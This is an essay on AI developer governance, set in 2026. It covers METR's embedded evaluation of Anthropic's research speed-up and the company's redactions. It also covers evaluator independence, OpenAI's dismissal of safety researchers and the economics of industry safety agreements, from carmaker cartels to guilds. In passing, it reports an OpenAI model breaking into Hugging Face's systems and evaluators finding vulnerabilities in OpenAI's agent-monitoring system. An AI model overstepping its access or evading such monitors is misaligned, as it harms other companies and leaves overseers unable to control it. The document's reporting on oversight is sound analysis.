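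### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives the best view so far of what outsiders can learn with access to a frontier developer. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their time was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

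METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, or its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

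Outsiders need to know this rate because it affects how long governments and other companies have to prepare. Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring impression in its August risk report, where it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it did not show readers how close the estimate was to two.

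The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's criticism may have contributed to this disclosure, and so may the law, which penalises companies for misleading investors but not for breaking a voluntary safety policy.

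Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it didn't want to speed up other developers. That reason, if true, is good for the public, because a faster race would be more dangerous. But a company that was only protecting its trade secrets would say the same thing, and readers can't see the redacted evidence to judge.

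Earlier redactions had mattered less. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. Lucas Sato, answering questions about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed what METR had left out, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He wrote that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions. He also thought it reasonable for a developer to review a public report of this kind, which METR had not intended as robust formal oversight.

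METR probably had to leave more out of its published findings in 2026 because it had seen more. The evidence that best shows how fast a company is improving its models is also what competitors would most like to have. Evaluators with deeper access may therefore be able to report a smaller share of what they find, unless they can report in full to a non-competitor, such as a regulator.

### Whether evaluators can be independent

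Karpf doubted from the start that embedded evaluators could restrain a company that let them in voluntarily. He pointed out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He compared Amodei's plan to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

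Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If investors in AI pay evaluators that much, the evaluators' income depends on the industry they assess. Karpf predicted that evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

The comparison with Andersen is weaker because METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, while Enron was one of Andersen's biggest clients. But METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and free usage. Karpf's worry about jobs also came up during the eleven weeks. One member of the team had been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

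Karpf quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR "is not meaningfully independent, is not sufficiently staffed" and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The first charge is the weakest, because METR has criticised Anthropic in ways that a mouthpiece for the company would be unlikely to. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also criticised the small sample and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Six months later, METR disputed Anthropic's account of the company's own threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing.

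Gyges is stronger on staffing. At a company with 5,300 employees, two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, which is about half a year's work for one person. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the process.

The charge about authority is the most serious. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but a promise about computing power is one of those that outsiders most need someone to verify. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed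 sources, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never delivered that amount.

METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody threatens it. Having several evaluators work at several developers would ease this problem a little, because a company that shut one out would look worse than its rivals. METR and Redwood Research have already spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitored its AI agents up to 21 July, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

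### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can't find everything themselves, so they need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

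The researchers rejected that account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

A developer must be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, and we can't tell whether OpenAI's complaint was fair without seeing the messages involved. But even if the complaint was fair, the case could affect outsiders. A month earlier Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but an OpenAI employee who now wants to tell an evaluator about a danger has to guess which details the company would consider sensitive, and the safest choice is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing rules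 on what staff may tell evaluators and having someone outside the company decide disputed cases.

### What developers gave up, and for whom

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The company has some substantial examples of this.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which its CEO, Dario Amodei, said cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic cited national security. The ban also kept its models away from competing Chinese developers, so insiders may have recovered part of the cost.

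In February 2026 the US Department of Defense insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, even though it had a contract worth up to $200 million at stake. Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products. This is good evidence of concern for outsiders, because the government punished Anthropic for keeping these limits. The refusal also won the company admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that.

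In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems first. This protected people who had never dealt with Anthropic, including anyone who relied on the repaired software. The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate, because the selected organisations could become paying customers and a large model is expensive to run for everyone.

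OpenAI also delayed its Astra model after the Hugging Face breach, and in September Altman said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the postponement didn't leave it short of money.

| Promise or decision | Who gains most | Cost to the developer | Record |
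|---|---|---|---|
| Test models and publish the results | Customers and the public | Low | Uneven, and sometimes late |
| Protect model weights | The developer and the public | Moderate | Outsiders can rarely check |
| Block help with biological weapons | The public | Moderate | Anthropic acted before it had proof of need |
| Set up the accord's four layers | The developer and the public | Low to moderate | Too recent to judge |
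| Admit evaluators | The public, if they can publish | Moderate | Anthropic admitted METR but withheld most of the key evidence |
| Hold back a dangerous model | The public | Uncertain, possibly high | Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview |
| Refuse certain military uses | People under surveillance or attack | High | Anthropic kept to it under pressure |
| Stop development if safeguards fall short | The public | Very high | Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so alone; OpenAI judges its own case |

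Developers have mostly kept promises when doing so took little sacrifice or also protected their own property and reputation, as Ellickson's theory would predict. A promise to stop would do the most for outsiders in a catastrophe, but Anthropic gave up its promise, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind attached exceptions to theirs. The military refusal and the decision on Mythos Preview don't fit this pattern as well. In both cases, one company acted without any agreement from its rivals to do the same. Within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of Defense. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, but it still gained a customer while Anthropic lost one.

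## What happens when competitors agree on safety or quality

When Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's terms, OpenAI gained a customer. If the two had agreed beforehand on what they would refuse, neither could have profited from the other's refusal. This is a common argument for letting competitors set standards together, but such an agreement can also reduce safety.

Suppose five pubs share a square, and drinkers prefer a pub with a clean kitchen. Each landlord pays for a thorough clean every week, partly to win customers from the other four. Then the landlords meet and realise that none of them gains customers while all five clean weekly. They agree to clean once a month and call this the hygiene standard for the square. All five save money, but a customer who gets food poisoning can't switch to a pub on the square with a cleaner kitchen.

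### Why firms that decide together may invest less

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, worked out when this happens by modelling two firms that sell similar products. Each firm chooses a level of sustainability, which could mean cleaner energy or better treatment of animals. Safety would work the same way if customers would pay more for it.

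The firms make two decisions. First each chooses v, at a cost of rv²/2, where r measures how expensive the improvement is. Then each sees what the other chose and decides how much to produce, q. Firm 1 can charge a price of

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

where a is the most that anyone would pay for the product with no sustainability. The price rises one for one with the firm's own sustainability and falls as it produces more. It also falls when the rival produces more, by an amount that depends on γ (gamma), which is near 0 if the products are very different and near 1 if they are almost the same.

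If firm 1 improves its product, it sells more, which lowers the price firm 2 can get. Firm 2 responds by producing less, which helps firm 1 further. So some of firm 1's gain comes at firm 2's expense. If the two firms decide together, they subtract firm 2's loss from firm 1's gain, so the improvement looks less worthwhile than it would to firm 1 deciding alone.

Schinkel and Spiegel's formulas give the following results when γ is 0.5, r is 2, and a is 100 more than the cost of making one unit. Buyers' surplus is the value buyers get from the products minus what they pay.

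| What the firms decide together | Sustainability | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 1,850 | 3,878 |
| Sustainability only | 19.0 | 47.6 | 1,905 | 3,401 |
| Output only | 33.3 | 44.4 | 1,852 | 2,963 |
| Both | 20.0 | 40.0 | 2,000 | 2,400 |

An agreement on sustainability cuts sustainability by 30% and raises profits by 3%. If a regulator required that the agreement leave buyers no worse off, the firms would have to return to the pre-agreement sustainability level of 27.1, and the agreement would achieve nothing.

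An agreement about output has the opposite effect and raises sustainability. The firms hold production down to keep prices high, so each extra sale brings in more profit. Since the two can still compete on sustainability, they try harder to win those sales with a better product. Buyers get a better product but pay so much more for it that they end up worse off.

Buyers can benefit from an output agreement if the products are close substitutes and improvements cost little. With γ at 0.8, the agreement raises sustainability to 71 and leaves buyers better off than competition would. But each firm loses about 1,020, when it could have earned about 1,330 by competing. A follow-up paper, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, found that in a broader version of the model, too, the output agreements that benefit buyers are unprofitable, so firms have no reason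 to make them.

All of this assumes that buyers can see how sustainable a product is and will pay for it. The firms care only about what buyers will pay for, and the model leaves out anyone who doesn't buy, such as a vegetarian who worries about chickens. If an improvement costs more than buyers will pay for it, the firms don't make it, whether they compete or cooperate.

The main result also reverses if one firm's improvement helps its rival enough. For example, customers may hear that "the industry" has cleaned up without knowing which firm did it. In the example model, the firms invest more by deciding together once an improvement raises the rival's price by more than a quarter of the amount it raises the firm's own. The earlier group-choice model had such a different result because one firm's restraint reduced a loss that all the firms shared, whereas here a firm's improvement mostly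 takes customers from its rival.

AI safety includes improvements that customers will pay for and improvements that mainly protect other people. A business will pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete its files, so a developer can win customers by making its agent more reliable. An agreement on reliability could weaken that competition and leave agents less reliable. But OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay for a test environment that would have kept its models out of Hugging Face's systems. Competition does little to produce that kind of safety. Developers might produce more of it by working together, because all of them get some of the blame when one developer's model breaks into another company's systems.

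### American carmakers and the smog devices

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the four big American carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors) and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution from cars. The government had encouraged them to work together on reducing that pollution.

The suit focused on a device that fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. Time's *Autos* reported that it cost the buyer $5 to $10 and that all cars had it from the 1963 models onwards. According to the government, the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but agreed to wait. The government also alleged that their executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. It said the companies fitted the controls only because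 firms outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would discourage the sort of joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want.

If the government was right, the agreement meant that no carmaker had to fear a rival would fit the device first, making other companies' cars look dirty or showing regulators that it could be done.

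The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on standards. Nobody had proved the delay in court. In a later group of lawsuits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

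The smog harmed the people who breathed it, including many who didn't own a car. Their governments tried to speak for them. Los Angeles County, New York City and four states were among those that asked to join the case, most of them to claim damages. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California heard objections at a public hearing but refused every request to join. He reasoned that the applicants mainly wanted to block the settlement, and that blocking it would delay the case and harm the existing parties. But he arranged for the Justice Department to keep the evidence so that people suing the carmakers could ask for it.

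### German carmakers and the size of a tank

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding over diesel cars. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it cooperated with the investigation from the start. The Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates the collusion from June 2009 to October 2014.

Many diesel cars inject a fluid called AdBlue into their exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides. Refilling the AdBlue tank is a nuisance, so carmakers wanted it to last until the car's yearly service. A small tank is cheaper and easier to fit, but it lasts the year only if the car uses the fluid sparingly and so emits more nitrogen oxides, as the campaign group Transport & Environment explained in *Cartel scandals reveal auto industry its own worst enemy*.

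The three carmakers coordinated tank sizes and how far a car could go between refills, and told each other how much fluid they expected cars to use. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said they had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required but colluded to limit its use, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

BMW accepted the fine but disputed the effect. In Rebstock's statement, *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the company said that the talks never influenced its products and that it had built its tanks well above the agreed sizes. It added that the Commission had recognised this and had dropped most of the original charges. If BMW is right, at least one member ignored the maximum. Documents from a court case in London suggest the coordination began earlier and was more serious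 than BMW described. heise online's *Dieselgate* reported that Volkswagen warned in an October 2006 email that if one manufacturer went its own way, it would hurt them all. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, says the claims in that case are unfounded.

Vestager complained that the companies had denied customers the chance to buy cleaner cars. But in *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, Ale-Chilet, Chen and colleagues modelled the European car market from 2007 to 2018 and estimated that both carmakers and buyers as a group gained from the collusion. The collusion also greatly reduced the penalties the companies could expect for breaking emission rules. After counting the extra pollution, the researchers estimated the overall loss to society at €1.57–5.57 billion.

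This result is worse for outsiders than any in Schinkel and Spiegel's model, where an agreement to do less hurts customers, who might complain. Here the customers shared in the gain. About 1.6 million diesel owners are now suing carmakers in London, but people who lived beside a busy road and didn't buy one of the cars had no part in the carmakers' talks and can't sue as customers.

### A slightly better life for Dutch chickens

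Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors made a more generous plan, called the Chicken of Tomorrow. By 2020, all the fresh chicken that supermarkets sold would come from birds that grew more slowly, lived several days longer and were kept at 19 per square metre instead of 21. The chains involved sold 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) had to decide whether the plan broke competition law. It surveyed about 1,600 consumers online, asking them to choose between different kinds of chicken at different prices. If someone prefers chicken from a roomier barn at €10 a kilo to ordinary chicken at €8, the extra room must be worth at least €2 a kilo to them. From many such choices, ACM's economists estimated that consumers would pay 68 cents more per kilo for the better treatment of the birds and 14 cents more for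 the environmental measures. The plan would add €1.46 per kilo to the price, 64 cents more than these improvements were worth to consumers. In January 2015 ACM announced in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that the plan restricted competition and would not benefit consumers on balance.

The survey may not be a good guide to what people would really pay. Bos, van den Belt and Feindt (2018) report in *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* that the survey also implied consumers would pay €11.99 more per kilo for chicken with one star under the Better Life label, a stricter standard run by an animal protection society. Ordinary chicken typically cost about €6 a kilo. In many countries where shops sell both labelled and ordinary chicken, the labelled kind gets only 5–10% of sales, according to Resource's *Ban on cut-price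 chicken may lead to successful food transition* (2021).

ACM also doubted that the supermarkets needed an agreement, since they already sold some higher-welfare chicken. Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* called this unconvincing because such chicken was a niche product. A chain that stopped selling cheap chicken might lose many customers to its rivals.

But by July 2017 every Dutch supermarket chain had its own brand of chicken based on the blocked plan. In 2020 ACM checked what the supermarkets were selling and reported in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* that nearly all the chicken came from birds with better lives than the plan had aimed for. By 2024 all fresh chicken in Dutch supermarkets had at least one star, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *Paving the way for higher welfare broiler breeds in the EU* (2024). One-star birds live for 56 days,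 with 12 to a square metre.

ACM took this as evidence that competition can improve welfare without an agreement. That seems right, but the chains were competing mainly over their public image, not for shoppers who wanted better chicken. In Wageningen University & Research's *Animal welfare and the market*, Elsje Oosterkamp and Luuk Vissers give more credit to Wakker Dier, an activist group that shamed supermarkets for selling fast-growing birds. The chains then removed the cheap chicken, so shoppers lost the choice that ACM had tried to protect. The plan may have helped even though it failed, because it gave the chains a ready-made standard to copy. But if they had all adopted it together, Wakker Dier would probably have found it harder to play one chain against another and push them further.

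The chickens bore the harm in this case, and ACM counted their suffering only as far as shoppers would pay to reduce it. But NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reported a poll for an environmental group that asked a different question and found that 65% of Dutch people supported the agreement. Someone can want a rule for everybody without wanting to pay extra while their neighbours buy cheaper chicken.

The improvement was also limited to meat sold in supermarkets. About two-thirds of Dutch chicken and pork is exported or, less often, sold to caterers, and farmers raise most of those animals to the legal minimum. Wakker Dier's campaign pressured Dutch shops with a local reputation to protect, and had less influence over foreign buyers.

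### Minimums, maximums and speed limits

The German carmakers also worked together in ways that the Commission did not pursue. For example, it saw no reason to pursue their joint quality requirements for parts of the exhaust system, because these were minimums and each company could still demand more. The agreement on tanks, by contrast, discouraged any company from doing better than the others.

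AI developers could set a minimum standard by agreeing to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Any developer could still test for other dangers. They would be setting a maximum if they agreed to limit outside evaluators' access, or agreed not to advertise a better safety record than a rival's. Companies are unlikely to announce a maximum like that, but a minimum can turn into one if every developer settles at it and treats doing more as a waste of money. One sign of this would be that no developer ever exceeds the common standard.

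A maximum on capability, such as Pachocki's "common limits", is another matter, because it leaves each company free to spend more on safety.

An agreement to slow down can help or harm outsiders, depending on what it delays. The American carmakers allegedly delayed something that protected outsiders, while pacing would delay something that threatens them. In AI, the two can be hard to separate, because a model that can break into software can also help people repair it. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to try to help with repairs without enabling break-ins, whereas a general agreement to wait might delay both.

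A speed limit also doesn't determine what developers do with the extra time. If all of them wait 14 days before using a new model to build the next, one might study the model's behaviour while another works on marketing. Schinkel and Spiegel found that firms that stopped competing on output competed harder on sustainability, so developers that couldn't race on speed might compete on safety instead. But they would do so only if customers paid for safety, and they could just as well compete on price. The agreement would protect outsiders better if it also set a minimum for safety work during the wait.

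### Whether rivalry makes AI developers safer

Anthropic's strategy has long depended on the idea that competition can improve safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting "market-like forces" push other companies to copy it, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Recruits are his main example of these forces, but he says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, that his method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

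In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. Each company might prefer that all of them take care, but fear falling behind if it did so alone. Companies would then need to cooperate, which is easier when they trust each other, share the gains and lose little if one of them cheats. Askell later joined Anthropic.

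Several events since 2025 fit Amodei's account. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic matched OpenAI's loss curve with its own. Consumers rushed to download Claude after Anthropic refused the military's terms. Because these practices and decisions were public, recruits, customers and rivals could respond to them.

The race to the top has spread safety practices more slowly than Amodei's account might suggest. In SaferAI's ratings, every developer's safety framework scored well below what it could have reached by copying the best parts of its rivals' frameworks. Published documents are very easy to copy, so competition over reputation must have been fairly weak, at least on what SaferAI measured.

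Part of the evidence for Askell and colleagues' worry is that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason for loosening their safety commitments. Companies may exaggerate the pressure from rivals to excuse something they wanted to do anyway, but Anthropic had spent years arguing that its example would lead others to raise their standards, and had little to gain by admitting that this wasn't enough. The Department of Defense, a much bigger customer than any user of a free app, also rewarded the company that accepted its terms.

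These episodes suggest that rivalry encourages practices that recruits and customers can see and that don't slow a company down much. It doesn't seem to make companies willing to stop, or even to slow down substantially. We can't be sure, because nobody has watched the same developers work with fewer rivals. But Amodei now wants governments and companies to limit the pace together, which he would have little reason to want if the race to the top could limit it.

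His two ideas can also conflict. If every developer had to give evaluators exactly the same access, recruits could no longer choose Anthropic because it offered more, and Anthropic would lose that reason to offer more. Requiring only a minimum level of access would preserve that reason, as long as recruits could find out which companies exceeded it.

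## How shared rules can keep competitors out

Every established company can still exceed a minimum standard, but a newcomer that can't meet it can't start. The sixth pub, for example, couldn't open because its founder couldn't afford soundproof doors.

### How a safety rule shuts people out

Cost is the most obvious obstacle, because a small company has to pay for much the same tests and paperwork as a large one. Suppose a rule requires ten full-time safety staff at $400,000 a year each. The total of $4 million is 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). A laboratory with 40 employees would have to increase its staff by a quarter. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, made a similar comparison and saw no sign that the September accord or draft laws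 scaled their duties to a company's size.

A rule can favour big companies even if they didn't design it. Google didn't write the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, but Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after it took effect in 2018, websites cut back on outside technology suppliers and mostly kept the large ones, such as Google. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

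A group can also write a standard around its members' own methods. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, faced competition from cheaper plastic conduit. A private fire-safety association was about to vote on allowing plastic in its model electrical code, which many cities and states adopt as law. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. That may have been a real danger, but a meeting packed with the industry's recruits was a poor way to assess it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an unnamed expert who warned of a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

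A rule requiring AI developers to monitor how people use their models and cut off anyone who misuses them would suit companies that run models on their own servers. A company that publishes its model's weights could not comply, even if the model is harmless, because it can't monitor or cut off people who have downloaded them.

Members can also refuse to deal with anyone outside the group. Google builds its own models and also rents computing power to other AI companies. If Google and the other big suppliers turned away customers who hadn't signed the developers' code of conduct, new companies would have to sign it to enter the market.

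A slowdown can preserve the existing order without excluding anyone. Suppose the leader and a follower each gain 10 points a month on some measure of capability, and the follower is 60 points, or six months, behind. If only the leader slows down, to 5 points a month, the follower catches up in a year. If both slow to 5, the follower stays 60 points behind and needs a year, instead of six months, to reach the leader's current level. The leader can sell its current model in the meantime, while a newcomer with nothing to sell has to rely on its investors' money.

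### What guilds did for their members

For centuries, anyone who wanted to practise a skilled trade in a European town usually had to join the trade's guild. A guild was an association of masters, and the local ruler normally gave it the sole right to practise its trade there. For *The European Guilds* (2019), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie collected thousands of observations of guilds from about 1000 to 1880. She concluded that guilds limited competition to enrich their members and shut out most women, Jews, migrants and poor people. In the part of the Black Forest she studied most closely, weavers also got the authorities to cap the price of yarn, at the expense of the spinners, many of them poor women.

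Rulers enforced these privileges and received fees, taxes and loans in return. Guilds therefore had more power than the ranchers of Shasta County, who enforced their norms without the state. Developers would gain similar power if their voluntary code became law.

Defenders of the guilds argue that buyers got something in return for the higher prices. A merchant in a distant city couldn't easily tell whether a bolt of cloth would wear well, so a guild that inspected and sealed it helped good weavers charge what their cloth was worth. The historian S. R. Epstein (1998) emphasized training more. A master who taught a boy for years lost money if the boy ran off once he became useful, and a guild could stop other masters from hiring him.

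Ogilvie replied that guild inspections were often cursory, that merchants and town governments also checked goods, and that people learned trades without guilds too. The guilds' entry rules support her argument. Many guilds charged a master's son less or let him skip requirements. He may have picked up some skill at home, but a guild that cared only about good cloth would have tested him like anyone else. It also wouldn't have rejected a skilled weaver for being Jewish. Some guilds probably assured quality, but they could have done so without most of these exclusions.

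### Why a profession may set its standard too high

The economist Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that an entry standard can help customers and still be stricter than they would want. In his model, customers can't tell good practitioners from bad ones, so everyone charges the same price, which reflects average quality. The best practitioners leave because they can earn more elsewhere, and average quality falls. A minimum standard removes the worst practitioners, which raises the price enough to bring back some of the best.

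Suppose a town has 100 healers who can each treat one patient, with skill spread evenly from 0 to 100 points. A healer could earn $2 per point of skill in another job. The keenest patient will pay up to $60 plus $3 for each point of average skill, and each further patient will pay $1 less than the one before. The healers' gain is what they earn from healing minus what they could earn in another job, and the patients' gain is the value they put on treatment minus its price.

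| Minimum skill | Healers working | Price | Healers' gain | Patients' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $80 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |
| 36 (best for the town) | 64 | $200 | $4,096 | $2,048 | $6,144 |
| 47 (best for the healers) | 53 | $228 | $4,266 | $1,405 | $5,671 |

If the healers set the standard to maximise their own total gain, they exclude 11 colleagues whom the town would rather keep. The healers as a group gain $170 from this, and patients lose $643. But patients are still much better off than with no standard. Leland found that a profession might also set its standard too low, though he saw more reason to expect one set too high.

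In this model, poor quality harms only customers. If a bad healer could start an epidemic, the town would want a minimum above 36, and the healers' choice might be about right or even too low. A strict standard for AI developers is likewise easier to justify if a badly made AI system could harm strangers than if it would only disappoint the people who paid for it.

### How diamond dealers shut out a cheat

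Diamond dealers in New York often hand each other valuable stones on credit. A dishonest buyer could hide the stones or take them abroad, and a court might never recover them. The law professor Barak Richman explains in *Stateless Commerce* (2017) how the dealers rely on reputation instead of the courts. They take disputes to arbitrators at their club. If a dealer doesn't pay an award, the club publicises his name, diamond exchanges in other countries hear of it, and dealers stop trading with him. Many dealers come from families that have been in the trade for generations and belong to the same Orthodox Jewish communities, so a cheat can lose his social standing and his children's prospects as well as his business.

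This system works because dealers collectively refuse to trade with anyone who cheats. If only the victim refused, the cheat could find other partners. But honest outsiders also find it hard to enter, since someone without relatives in the trade has little reputation to lose, so dealers are slow to give him credit. Richman has argued that collective refusals of this kind can be worth allowing where courts can't protect honest trade. Whether a refusal is worth allowing depends on what it punishes. Shutting out a dealer for not paying his debts protects everyone who trades on credit, but shutting him out for charging less would protect only the other dealers' profits.

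### The charge of moat-digging

In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* uses the word for the companies' request for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had made much the same charge three days after Amodei's first essay, as reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Speaking for himself and naming no company, he said that firms asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

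Ferguson had a reason to object to combining an agreement to slow down with regulation that keeps newcomers out. If established companies agree to slow down but anyone can enter the market, a newcomer can win their customers by moving faster. Regulation that keeps newcomers out removes that risk. But a slowdown that protects the public also needs such regulation, because it would fail if a less careful newcomer could go faster. We therefore can't tell from the combination which kind of slowdown the companies want.

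Open-weight developers and their supporters worry most about mandatory testing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford the independent tests that Amodei wants, and that limits on open models would hurt smaller firms. It quoted the technologist Arnaud Bertrand summarizing Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Some opponents of restrictions have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run them.

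State attorneys general have been more concerned about safety than competition. In September, 26 of them asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents and safety decisions by people who don't have to maximise profit (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). They also wanted states to keep their own laws. Oregon's attorney general said the companies shouldn't police themselves (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chen wrote that the coalition also opposed shielding the leading companies from competition, but the Illinois office didn't list that demand. Government testers could still reduce the risk of entrenchment, because they don't compete with the companies they test.

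Amodei had answered the charge in an August post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. For a company just over that line, the ten safety staff would cost 0.8% of revenue, which is unlikely to ruin it. The exemption is risky, though, because a small company could also build a dangerous model.

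He also wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would limit only the very best models, which "helps challengers, including open-weights". That is hard to reconcile with his assurance a month later that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Perhaps he meant that followers could close the gap but the leaders would keep their order. Under such a rule, a follower could catch up with the leader, but the limit would apply to it too as soon as it tried to overtake.

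### Distillation and whom the rules protect

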